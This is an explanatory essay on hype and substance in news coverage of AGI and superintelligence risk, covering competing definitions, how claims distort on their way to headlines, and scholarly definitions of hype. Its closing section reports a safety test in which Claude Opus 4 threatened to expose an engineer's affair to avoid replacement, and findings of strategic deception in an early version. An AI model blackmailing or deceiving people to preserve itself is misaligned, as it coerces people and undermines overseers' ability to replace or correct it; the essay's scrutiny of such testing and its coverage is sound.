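# Hype and substance in news coverage of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence risk

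## What AGI and superintelligence mean, and how claims about them reach the news

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do the full range of human cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Twenty years ago both were fringe interests. Today OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two leading AI developers, say they are building AGI, and some researchers at such companies believe that superintelligence could end human life. News organisations report these beliefs, often as a predicted date or a percentage chance, and critics disagree about how well they do it. Some complain that reporters inflate dangers nobody has yet observed and neglect harms already happening, while others complain that they still treat the subject as science fiction. Both complaints are hard to judge because people in the field use "AGI" and "superintelligence"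 in several incompatible ways.

### Definitions of AGI

Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind, suggested the term "AGI" in the early 2000s to Ben Goertzel, a colleague who was planning a book about machines with broad abilities. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg recalled that he meant it as the name of a field of study. People online soon began asking when AGI would arrive, using the term for a thing that Legg had never defined. Mark Gubrud had already used the term in a 1997 paper for a nanotechnology conference, but this emerged only later. *Position* (2023) reproduces Gubrud's definition in a comparison of early proposals. The definition covered systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.

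The best-known definition of AGI today is in OpenAI's charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "most" means a system could qualify even if humans still did some of that work better. OpenAI has also used other definitions. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, point to a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by the ability to generate $100 billion in profit.

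Legg prefers what he calls minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. The agent needs only an ordinary person's ability, but it must have it across all of these tasks. Legg would test for it in two stages. The system first takes a large battery of tasks for which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. If it passes, a team with full access to the system's internals gets a month or two to look for any ordinary cognitive task it cannot do. The system counts as minimal AGI only if the team finds none.

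Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, has a much more demanding definition of AGI. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that it must show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all", including those of the greatest scientists and artists, as well as physical skill. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the accompanying "Einstein Test", a test of whether a model with only the knowledge people had in 1911 could derive general relativity.

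Suppose an AI system writes software, drafts contracts, keeps accounts and answers customers better than the people now paid to do so, and that such work makes up most of the economy. But when shown a photograph of two cars, it cannot work out that the blue one only looks smaller because it is farther away, a weakness Legg named as typical of the models of late 2025. The system is AGI under OpenAI's charter but not under Legg's definition, because almost anyone can judge the cars. If engineers fixed that fault and every other fault testers could find, the system would be minimal AGI by Legg's definition, but Hassabis would still not call it AGI until it could do what Einstein did. The definitions also cannot be ranked from least to most demanding, because a system that equalled the ordinary person at everything but surpassed nobody would meet Legg's definition and not OpenAI's.

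Something like this happened in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026) reports that Legg told the Financial Times it was too early to say so. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra's results with tests researchers have proposed over the years, notes that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or a test. It also found no generally accepted test for judging their claims. Astra scored 97.6% on a benchmark of very hard mathematics and 72.6% on one that involves operating a computer. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, it scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected the model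 to the test.

In a 2025 interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, *Q&A*, the technology critic Max Read said that AGI does not mean anything, because no widely accepted definition comes with a way of measuring it, and urged journalists to drop the term. That seems too strong. Legg's definition does come with a procedure, and a person who forecasts minimal AGI by a given year can turn out to be wrong. But Read's complaint is fair when a report gives a date without a definition. In December 2025 Legg gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028. A month later Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away, though later in 2026 he shortened that to two or three. Legg's forecast and Hassabis's first one look like a disagreement between two leaders of the same company, but much of the gap comes from their definitions. Legg says that people who give him very different timelines often turn out to be using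 the word differently, and that some of them expect the same events he does.

### Superintelligence and its dangers

Superintelligence, or ASI, is an even vaguer term than AGI. Legg has tried several times to define it and found a serious problem with every attempt. Roughly, he means a system that is as general as AGI and somehow far beyond what humans can reach. Hassabis gives the examples of thinking in fourteen dimensions and plugging weather satellites into one's brain.

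Much of the confusion comes from treating generality and intelligence as a single scale. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that they are separate, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean ASI (artificial superintelligence). Warnings of extinction mostly concern superintelligence, but someone who has read that AGI is two years away can easily think the warnings refer to that date.

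An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Headlines tend to mention only extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that without better alignment he expected humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently, and that most people could then die. Axios reported the remark in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if everybody survived. A forecast that most people could die is also different from a forecast of extinction, though both are usually called "doom".

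Alignment, which Christiano wants more of, means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, or, in OpenAI's phrase, making it "aligned with human intent". The problem can arise without superintelligence. In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, described it as making sure that systems with high-level goals do not reach them in ways nobody anticipated. The article's example is a mortgage company whose software digs so far into an applicant's data that it breaks privacy law. The worry about superintelligence is the same, but applied to a system that people could no longer correct.

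In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research faster. The idea goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discusses Good's argument alongside the evidence people now cite for it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. In November the evaluation group METR, in a report that Anthropic commissioned, estimated that a year of the company's progress would previously have taken two years, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty".

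These figures describe AI speeding up research that people still direct, which is much less than Good had in mind. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the technical work, Wen (2026) counts repeated optimisation as recursive self-improvement only if the system also gets better at producing the next improvement. Wen found that researchers had achieved this in limited settings, but that nobody had yet established self-improvement that was unrestricted or that reliably accelerated.

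### From source to headline

A claim about any of these things can first appear in several kinds of source, each with its own weaknesses. A research paper describes a method and its limits, but companies often publish papers without outside review. A model safety report, which developers call a system card, is released with a new model and lists what the company tested for and found. It can run to hundreds of pages, so reporters tend to pick one episode from it. A company announcement is a form of advertising, though it contains facts. An open letter is worded generally because it has to suit everyone who signs it. People interviewed give spoken, hedged answers to someone else's questions. Social media posts are short, and no editor checks them.

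A news story can report any of these without losing much, if the reporter has time to make calls. When DeepMind published a long paper on AGI safety in April 2025, Fortune (2025) described the company's plan for preventing misuse, noted its criticisms of rival companies, and asked Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, for an outside opinion. Aguirre praised the effort but was not satisfied with it.

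In Hassabis's January interview, Kantrowitz asked whether the world had already passed AGI, as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wished everyone would agree. Hassabis said absolutely not, gave his definition, and said that today's systems were nowhere near it. Kantrowitz objected that a machine able to do all that would be superintelligent. Hassabis replied that of course it would not, because Einstein did it with a human brain. He was using Einstein as an example of a level that AI has not reached.

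A claim like this may next pass through a wire agency, such as Reuters or AFP, which sells reports of a few hundred words to many outlets at once. These reports include the speaker's name, the date and the best quotation, but seldom the question that prompted the answer or the definition the speaker was using. Every outlet that prints the agency's copy then omits the same details.

Rewriting another outlet's story adds new errors. *Google DeepMind CEO*, a rewrite by the German technology site heise online, kept the five-to-ten-year timeline and the swipe at Altman, but it said the coming Einstein would have "abilities and a pace" that humans could hardly match, if at all. Hassabis had reserved such powers for superintelligence, which he had distinguished from AGI minutes earlier. Background paragraphs lose details in the same way. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it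 knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO* turned this into a claim to have the necessary tools and dropped the qualifier.

An editor often writes the headline, and many people read it without the article. heise online's headline, "The next Einstein could be an AI", turned a level that AI had failed to reach into one it might soon reach. A month later Hassabis told a summit in New Delhi that AGI meant the full range of human cognitive abilities. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) quoted him to that effect, but in its headline AGI must surpass human intelligence, which is closer to a definition of ASI. Some outlets take more care. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* kept the word "minimal" in the headline and explained it in the text, but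 it lost some of Legg's uncertainty by reducing "it could be one year, it could be five years" to roughly two years.

Broadcast news has the least room for detail. *What happens when AI models can improve themselves?* (Donevan, Detrow and Yu, 2026), an item for the American public radio network NPR, introduced recursive self-improvement with a two-sentence summary online. According to the summary, the leading labs "may be shockingly close" to achieving it, and models could then build better models without human involvement or perhaps even awareness. The summary includes the hedge "may" but omits Wen's distinction between AI that helps with research and AI that runs the whole loop, without which "close" has no clear meaning.

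Communication researchers describe two ways such choices affect the public, agenda-setting and framing. Agenda-setting is the influence of coverage on which subjects people think important. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the key issues of the 1968 presidential campaign. The voters' ranking matched the emphasis of the news they followed almost exactly. Framing is the choice of words, sources and context that shapes how readers understand an event. Axios, for example, made a 10% chance of catastrophe sound alarming by imagining Boeing's head of safety announcing those odds before takeoff, but added that inside a lab the same figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology.

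### Waves of coverage since 2015

In January 2015 about 70 researchers met privately in San Juan, Puerto Rico, at an AI safety conference run by the Future of Life Institute. The institute then published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which was mostly about benefits and mentioned "potential pitfalls" in passing. CNET and BBC News presented it as a call to protect humanity from machines and to rein in research. Popular Science objected that neither outlet had quoted anyone who worked on the document. Selman, who had contributed to it, told the magazine that it was meant to calm the press down about superintelligence, and Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed at the coverage. Elon Musk soon committed $10 million to the institute's research programme, speaking of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover,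 and Popular Science added a note admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. The headlines had misdescribed the letter but were closer to the views of some of the people involved.

In March 2023, the signatories of the institute's next famous letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, a request that was newsworthy without exaggeration. That May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Cognitive Revolution's *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg* mentions that Legg signed it. Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, so reporters could now quote the heads of the leading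 companies on extinction directly.

News coverage in 2025 focused on when AGI would arrive. In March, Ezra Klein of the New York Times wrote that people in AI labs and government kept telling him AGI was about to happen, and his colleague Kevin Roose warned that most people were underestimating it. In April, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a scenario with specific dates in which AI takes over AI research and, in one of two endings, wipes out humanity.

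By April 2026, OpenAI was moving away from the term "AGI". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compared the principles Altman published that month with the 2018 charter and found that the new document said less about AGI and more about who holds power. Five months later, Brockman announced "the AGI era". On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow its releases. On 16 September, Google DeepMind launched an institute for essays on AGI, whose directors wrote that they expected the remaining gaps in AI's abilities to close soon. The same month, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives, in a post that drew more than 110 million views on X.

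## What makes a report hype

Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon note in *Technology hypes* that the word "hype" suggests both a pattern, in which attention and confidence rise and later fall, and a judgement that people are reacting badly. Someone who calls the coverage of the Anthropic researcher's resignation hype might mean that the accusations lacked evidence, that reporters exaggerated them, or just that there was too much coverage. Scholars have based definitions of hype on each of these complaints, so an article can be hype under one definition but not another.

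### Claims without support

*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) gives perhaps the strictest definition of hype and applies it to AI researchers as well as journalists. It counts as hype any claim about a system's performance, story about its capabilities or description of it that is not "empirically or rigorously theoretically supported". Empirical support means well-designed, reproducible research whose results hold outside the original experiment and are described precisely. Theoretical support means a proof from statistics or mathematics. Of these requirements, precision matters most for reporters. A reporter may write that a model does well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, but not that the model understands language.

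A reader can apply this test without guessing at anyone's motives, but it rules out too much news about the future. Nobody can run an experiment on a machine that does not exist, and no theorem gives the year in which AGI will arrive, so the test counts every forecast of AGI as hype, however careful. Read literally, the definition also covers a confident statement that AGI is a century away, although Thais clearly has overestimates in mind and describes the expectation of AGI in the near future as perhaps the most widespread belief about AI that lacks a scientific basis. The definition does not distinguish a forecast based on years of measured trends from one that an executive made up on stage.

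Placani (2024), in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, defines hype as "the misrepresentation and over-inflation of AI capabilities and performance". This definition requires a gap between what people say a system does and what it does, so an unsupported claim that happens to be right is not obviously hype. Placani is mostly concerned with anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to nonhuman things, and treats it as a component of hype. One example is a 2018 New York Times article about AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which had beaten the chess program Stockfish. According to the article, AlphaZero "seemed to express insight", toyed with its opponent and was "wiser". AlphaZero did win, and it examined far fewer positions per second than Stockfish, so there was something real to explain. But toying with an opponent requires intentions towards it, and nothing in the games showed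 that AlphaZero had any.

Placani describes two ways anthropomorphism can go wrong. A person can attribute a quality that the machine lacks, which is a factual error, or attribute one on too little evidence, which is an inferential error. In 2022 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious". Placani thinks AI is far from sentient, but it is easier to show that the suggestion lacked evidence than that it was false, because there is no agreed test for consciousness. Describing a machine in human terms is not always a mistake. *Are You Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2024), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, points out that a robot may really have a face or walk like a person, and that later machines may have more demanding human features. Human terms in an article still have to be checked against what the machine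 does.

The philosopher Kristen Intemann is more accepting of forecasts. In *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”* (2022), she defines hype in science communication as inappropriate exaggeration of benefits, or of the evidence for them. She considers some exaggeration unavoidable, because all scientific reasoning goes beyond the data and because readers want to know what a finding will mean for them. Exaggeration becomes inappropriate when it keeps a particular audience from getting what it needs, or when the evidence is too weak given the harm that being wrong could do. A grant application, which experts will read, can therefore emphasize a project's potential benefits more than a newspaper article can.

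Intemann's example of serious harm is hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that several heads of state promoted against COVID-19 in 2020. They relied on two studies with fewer than forty patients each, neither a randomised controlled trial. Hope was understandable when no treatment existed, but patients who took the drug for lupus then faced shortages, and some COVID-19 patients refused to join trials of other treatments. Intemann's definition explains why the promotion was wrong even if some of those leaders were sincere. It also means that honest people may disagree about whether a story is hype because they disagree about which mistakes are worse, and they cannot settle that disagreement by counting superlatives.

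### Rising attention and the uses of a promise

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) measure hype in American newspapers in *Disappointment or hype?*, and they require both hype rhetoric and rising media attention. Hype rhetoric means talk of revolutions and breakthroughs, and superlatives that raise expectations. The rise in attention is relative, so fifty articles in a year can be enough if there were far fewer the year before. When the total is also large, they call it "massive-scale hype", because in their view a subject that fills the news has more influence on the public, governments and investors.

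Neither condition depends on whether the coverage is accurate. A newspaper could meet both in a busy year by accurately reporting a real breakthrough and calling it one. This is convenient for research, because people coding articles can identify superlatives more reliably than they can judge claims about machine learning. But it makes the conditions much less useful for judging whether the press misled its readers.

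Vicsek and colleagues take their approach from the sociology of expectations, a field that studies how predictions affect the present. Brown and Michael (2003) proposed in *A Sociology of Expectations*, one of the field's early texts, that scholars stop trying to see into the future and instead study how people use it now "to marshal resources, coordinate activities and manage uncertainty". Suppose a company promises a technology. Investors who believe the promise fund researchers and equipment, and other companies start similar projects to avoid being left behind. The company now has to deliver, and the promised future has become somewhat more likely because people acted on it. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, call this the "performative force of expectations".

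In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation, with AGI research as an explicit purpose. Tech Policy Press' *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* describes a loop in which trillions of dollars of investment both require hype and add to it. Neither the investment nor the hype determines whether the promise of AGI is true. Brown and Michael warn that how people represent a future is distinct from what happens, and that the past is "littered with failed futures". They had studied the transplanting of animal organs into humans, a field whose promise had changed a great deal over the years.

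Definitions of hype differ on whether it has to be deliberate. *Expanding hype literacy to protect democracy*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes hype as "a deliberate project" that steers people's sense of the possible towards futures that often benefit elites. Intemann doesn't require intent, and the loop described above would work just as well if everyone in it were sincere. A journalist can rarely prove what an executive privately believes, so a definition that requires intent would leave most cases undecided.

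### Deep hype

Ordinary hype is short-lived. Bareis and colleagues describe people who urge others to act at once, before an opportunity closes, and who lose interest when the hype collapses. Talk of AGI, however, has gone on for two decades. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains this persistence with the term "deep hype", which means long-term overpromising about the transformation of civilisation. The promises rest on many linked uncertainties about an undefined future, which makes them "nearly impossible to verify in the present". The hype is deep because the promised change is deep, its effects would be complex, and the timescale is long.

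Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine uncertainties about AGI. Four concern what it is, what it would be used for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, geopolitics, human survival and ethics. Each gives promoters flexibility. For example, a company can change its target without admitting failure if nobody has settled what AGI is. When AGI always seems close but has no firm date, investors feel they must hurry, and there is no missed deadline to disappoint them.

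The theory of deep hype fits some statements about AGI better than others. Hassabis has said that if AGI solves certain basic problems, people will travel to the stars and colonise the galaxy, which no one alive is likely to be able to disprove. But Belsunces Gonçalves also cites Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, which people can check using Legg's test for minimal AGI. Amodei's 2024 statement that such AI could arrive as early as 2026, or much later, is harder to check. The dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI is good evidence for the theory, since Brockman and Legg disagreed about the same model. Deep hype is therefore a fair description of promises that have no definition or date, but not of every AGI forecast, because some can be checked.

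### Words with two meanings

Ordinary words can also make news stories vague. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, examine terms such as "reasoning", "hallucination" and "agent", which have a rich everyday meaning and a much narrower technical one. They coin the word "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using such terms to evoke the everyday meaning while being able to fall back on the technical one if challenged.

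LaCroix and colleagues show how this happens with the word "reasoning". A well-known paper by Wei and colleagues found that language models solved more problems if they first wrote out intermediate steps, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. They said they were leaving open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", but the paper's title says that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". Later technical reports, including OpenAI's for GPT-4, described improved scores on standard tests as improved "reasoning capabilities". A newspaper that then uses the word is several documents removed from the original caveat. The word "hallucination" has spread in a similar way. A model that invents a reference has not misperceived anything, because it has no senses. Yet LaCroix and colleagues quote a headline in which Anthropic's chief executive claims that AI models hallucinate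 less than humans do, as though both were doing the same thing.

LaCroix and colleagues accept that glosslighting can be unintentional, that journalists may be justified in adopting a term researchers already use, and that "agent" has a long and legitimate technical history. This creates a difficulty for them, because if a speaker need not intend to mislead, the word is objectionable only when it does mislead, and that depends on what the system can do. If an "agent" does book flights unaided, a reader who is told so has learned something true, but would be wrong to conclude that the agent is to blame for booking the wrong one, since moral responsibility belongs only to the everyday meaning of the word. Reporters can avoid most of these problems by saying what the system did, on what task and with how much help.

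### Predictions of catastrophe

Vicsek and colleagues count only very positive or grandiose expectations as hype, though they mention that other scholars include dystopian fears. By their definition, a front page announcing that AI will kill everyone is not hype, however weak its evidence. Intemann also reserves the word for optimism and calls the pessimistic equivalent "alarmism". The two do similar damage, but Intemann separates them because hype sacrifices accuracy for enthusiasm while alarmism sacrifices it for caution or fear, and because people may reasonably demand different amounts of evidence for benefits and dangers.

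Sociologists of expectations find that promises shape what people expect and do, and warnings can have the same effect. In *Avian flu*, Nerlich and Halliday studied how scientists and the media used frightening statistics and metaphors to create expectations and prompt action in British reports of an impending pandemic in early 2005. Warnings are even harder to separate from promises in the case of AI, because a prediction that superintelligence will wipe out humanity includes the claim that machines will far surpass people, which would also help sell the technology. Both that claim and the claim that the machines will be lethal can be exaggerated. Lee Vinsel calls criticism that adopts a technology's inflated claims in this way "criti-hype", and Belsunces Gonçalves likewise treats exaggerated dangers as part of AGI hype. If hype were defined only as enthusiasm, the same claim about capability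 would count as hype in a company's brochure but not in a warning.

A warning based on thin evidence is not necessarily hype. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt noticed damage to the eggs of mice in her control group and traced it to bisphenol A, a chemical that had leached from their plastic cages after someone washed the cages with the wrong detergent. Manufacturers also used the chemical in baby bottles. Hunt warned the public, and industry representatives called her an alarmist because her study was small and had been done on mice. Intemann thinks the warning may well have been appropriate, because the possible harm to infants was serious enough to justify acting on limited evidence.

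People who warn of extinction from AI can argue in the same way, with far higher stakes. Taken far enough, though, the argument would excuse any warning, because a sufficiently terrible outcome would make up for any lack of evidence. False alarms also do harm. Some patients stopped taking calcium channel blockers for high blood pressure after American news services reported in 1995 that the drugs might be raising the risk of a heart attack by 60% for the 60 million people taking them. The reports left out that the danger was mainly to patients who already had heart disease, and that the studies had looked at short-acting versions in unusually high doses.

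High stakes can justify publishing a warning early, but they do not strengthen the evidence. A reporter can pass on the warning and still say how strong the evidence is. Hunt's warning was defensible as long as people knew the evidence came from mice. A story about extinction is likewise defensible on weak evidence if readers can tell that the danger is inferred from theory and trends, and that other experts reject that inference.

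### Mistakes, lies and speculation

Unlike hype, ordinary errors have no particular direction. A reporter who misreads a table may make a model look worse than it is. Hype also does not require a false statement, since a story can mislead by what it leaves out. Hype also differs from lying, which requires intent and often involves fabrication. Intemann objects to calling the blood-testing company Theranos a case of hype, as some writers have, because it invented claims about what its technology could do, which is fraud. In a case closer to AI, Thais mentions that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and exaggerated its performance. Rules against misconduct already cover such cases, whereas hype can grow out of sound research.

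Speculation is not hype either if it is clearly labeled as speculation. A newspaper that presents "AI 2027" as a scenario, says who wrote it and explains what it assumes has not exaggerated, even if none of the events it describes happen. It would be hype to report only the ending in which humanity dies and say that experts expect it, because readers would take the speculation for a finding.

### Four test cases

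Definitions of hype may disagree about unsupported claims that later come true. In 2017 Jensen Huang said of self-driving cars that "we can realize this vision right now", which Thais cites as hype. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but that does not make his claim about 2017 true. If he had instead said, with no more evidence, that such taxis would be on the streets within ten years, Thais would still have to call that hype. It is doubtful that Placani's definition would cover it, because the forecast did not misrepresent what happened. A sociologist of expectations might add that promises like Huang's helped to raise the money that made them come true.

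Thais has the better rule here, because otherwise nobody could call a forecast hype until its date had passed. A forecast made without good evidence is a guess, even if it comes true. But if claims that critics dismissed as unsupported keep coming true, the critics may have been asking for too much evidence. Thais also objected to claims that language models could reason, partly because the models did much worse than people on certain tests of abstraction and planning. Two years later, GPT-6 Astra had all but solved a benchmark of very hard mathematics. That result is a reason to take the next such claim more seriously, though it doesn't show that the earlier claims had good evidence behind them.

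A news story can accurately quote an unsupported claim and still be hype because of what it leaves out. Intemann discusses news articles about injections of platelet-rich plasma, a treatment popular with injured athletes. Most of them truthfully reported that famous players swore by the treatment, without saying that science supported it, but failed to mention that clinical trials had looked for a benefit in many such injuries and found none. Intemann calls this implicit hype. By the same standard, a story that correctly quoted Brockman on the arrival of AGI was hype if it didn't mention that his claim lacked a definition and a test.

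A headline can exaggerate a true finding. In 2016 the Washington Post reported on a trial of stem cells in eighteen stroke patients under the headline "Stanford researchers 'stunned' by stem cell experiment that helped stroke patient walk". The trial had no comparison group and was designed only to test safety, so it could not show that the cells had helped anyone walk. Six patients suffered serious adverse effects. The article explained that the trial was small and tested only safety. The lead scientist, Gary Steinberg, warned against overselling the results, but also told the paper that a 71-year-old patient who had needed a wheelchair "was walking again".

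Intemann holds both the researchers and the journalist responsible. Steinberg supplied a vivid anecdote that the study could not interpret, and the newspaper presented it as cause and effect. Sometimes the reporter is almost entirely responsible, as with heise online's headline about the next Einstein. Under Vicsek and colleagues' definition, a single headline like this is not yet hype, because hype also requires a rise in attention.

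A sober article may be one of a thousand on the subject that week. Thais, Placani and Intemann would not call it hype. Vicsek and colleagues would find no hype rhetoric in it, though it adds to the volume of coverage they measure. A thousand careful articles can still set the agenda and crowd out other subjects. Editors may have divided their space badly, or the week's news may have justified the coverage. Either way, it would be odd to blame the writer of one accurate article for the total volume.

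### A working definition

Here, hype means a claim about AI, hopeful or fearful, that is stronger than the evidence available when someone made it, and that spreads on rising attention. A claim can be too strong in its certainty, scope or date, and an omission counts if it leaves readers believing more than the evidence supports. A report is hype if it makes such a claim or passes one on without the information readers need to discount it. The same fault in an article on a subject nobody is following is just exaggeration. News coverage of AI has grown enormously since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so the attention condition now excludes very little, and most arguments about whether a story is hype are about its evidence.

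The opposite fault is dismissal, which makes a capability or a danger look less well supported than it is. A journalist might reject a measured result because the company that published it had something to sell, or treat a warning as science fiction without looking at the reasons for it.

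## Demonstrated capabilities and speculative risks

Whether a report is hype or dismissal depends on how strong the evidence is, but people arguing about AI coverage often sort evidence into only two grades, demonstrated capabilities and speculative risks. A demonstrated capability is something people have observed an AI system do under stated conditions. A speculative risk is a harm that has not occurred but that someone infers from trends, theory or judgement. Much AI news falls between the two, such as a report that a model blackmailed a fictional executive, where the behaviour was real but nobody was harmed. Six grades of evidence work better than two because each lets a reporter write something different.

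### Grades of evidence

The best evidence of a danger is harm that has already happened. A reporter can state as fact what happened, who was harmed and how badly. But one incident doesn't show how common such harm is, and its cause may stay unclear for months, particularly if people also misconfigured the system.

In a controlled test, researchers build a situation, run a model through it many times and count what happens. A reporter can then write that the model did something in a certain number of runs out of a hundred in that set-up. The test does not support a general claim such as "the model blackmails people", because the rate depends on the set-up as much as on the model. Researchers can also change a single feature of a test and see whether the behaviour disappears, which they cannot do with an accident.

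A benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed set of tasks marked by a fixed rule. A reporter can use it to support a claim that names the benchmark, gives the date and includes a comparison. The test conditions usually matter too, as GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 under different conditions. A high score doesn't show that the model can do the job the benchmark resembles.

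An extrapolated trend extends past measurements into the future, so reporters should state it as a conditional. For example, a story might say that if scores keep rising as they have since a given date, models will reach a certain level by a later date. The reporter should also mention what might stop the rise, such as a shortage of money or chips.

Theoretical arguments, such as Good's case for an intelligence explosion, are even further from observation. A reporter can write that someone argues for a conclusion, give the main steps and say which ones other experts reject, but can't report the conclusion as a finding. Ignoring such arguments would still be a mistake, because nobody will be able to observe human extinction and report on it afterwards, so all the evidence about it has to be indirect.

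The weakest evidence is an opinion without reasons, such as Brockman's announcement that AGI had arrived. It shows that the speaker holds the view, or at least wants people to think so. A reporter can quote it with the speaker's name, job and financial interest. An expert's bare opinion is stronger evidence than a stranger's, especially if the expert has a good forecasting record, but readers cannot check it. A departing employee's warning on social media has the same weakness unless it includes facts or reasons.

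These grades measure how far a claim is from direct observation, so a sound argument can be worth more than a badly made benchmark. They apply to claims, and a single event can support several claims to very different degrees. A break-in by an AI model counts as observed harm when the claim is that models can break into companies, but it supports at most one step of a theoretical argument that AI will one day overpower humanity. Many misleading headlines about AI present good evidence for a modest claim as support for a bigger one.

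### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a 120-page system card. In a passage on "opportunistic blackmail", Anthropic described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model could read emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. When the emails described the new system as more capable but with the same values, Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. It did so more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

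In the next paragraph, Anthropic explained that it had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Given more options, the model strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision. Anthropic did not think this or the other worrying behaviour it found in Opus 4 was "a major new risk".

This evidence comes from a controlled test, which a headline can make clear in a few words. Semafor's *Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) did so by adding "in simulations". The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* reads like a description of how the product behaves, though the article mentioned the fictional company and the forced choice. Axios' headline, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), is easier to defend because one test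 is enough to show an ability. Fortune (2025) was fair in telling readers both that the test was "fictional and highly contrived" and that it showed the model was capable of unethical strategic reasoning.

*New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (Shibu, 2025), an article for Entrepreneur, went well beyond the evidence. Its headline told readers that the model would likely blackmail them if they tried to shut it down, but nothing in the system card supports that prediction. The test gave the model access to email, a secret it could use for blackmail and no other way to avoid being shut down. A person who closes a chat window does not create those conditions. The line under the headline correctly reported that Opus 4 chose blackmail 84% of the time "when given the choice between blackmail and being deactivated".

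PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* used the same figure in its headline, as "84% of rollouts". A rollout is one complete run of a test, but few readers of a games magazine will know that, and without the test scenario the number could be mistaken for how often Claude blackmails people in ordinary use. The headline also quoted a finding that the model engages in strategic deception more than any other the testers had studied. That finding came from Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, which had tested an early version of Opus 4 that was much too willing to follow harmful instructions. Anthropic dealt with that fault before release. It believed the finished model was roughly in line with others on the market, but it had no results from Apollo's tests on that model to confirm this.

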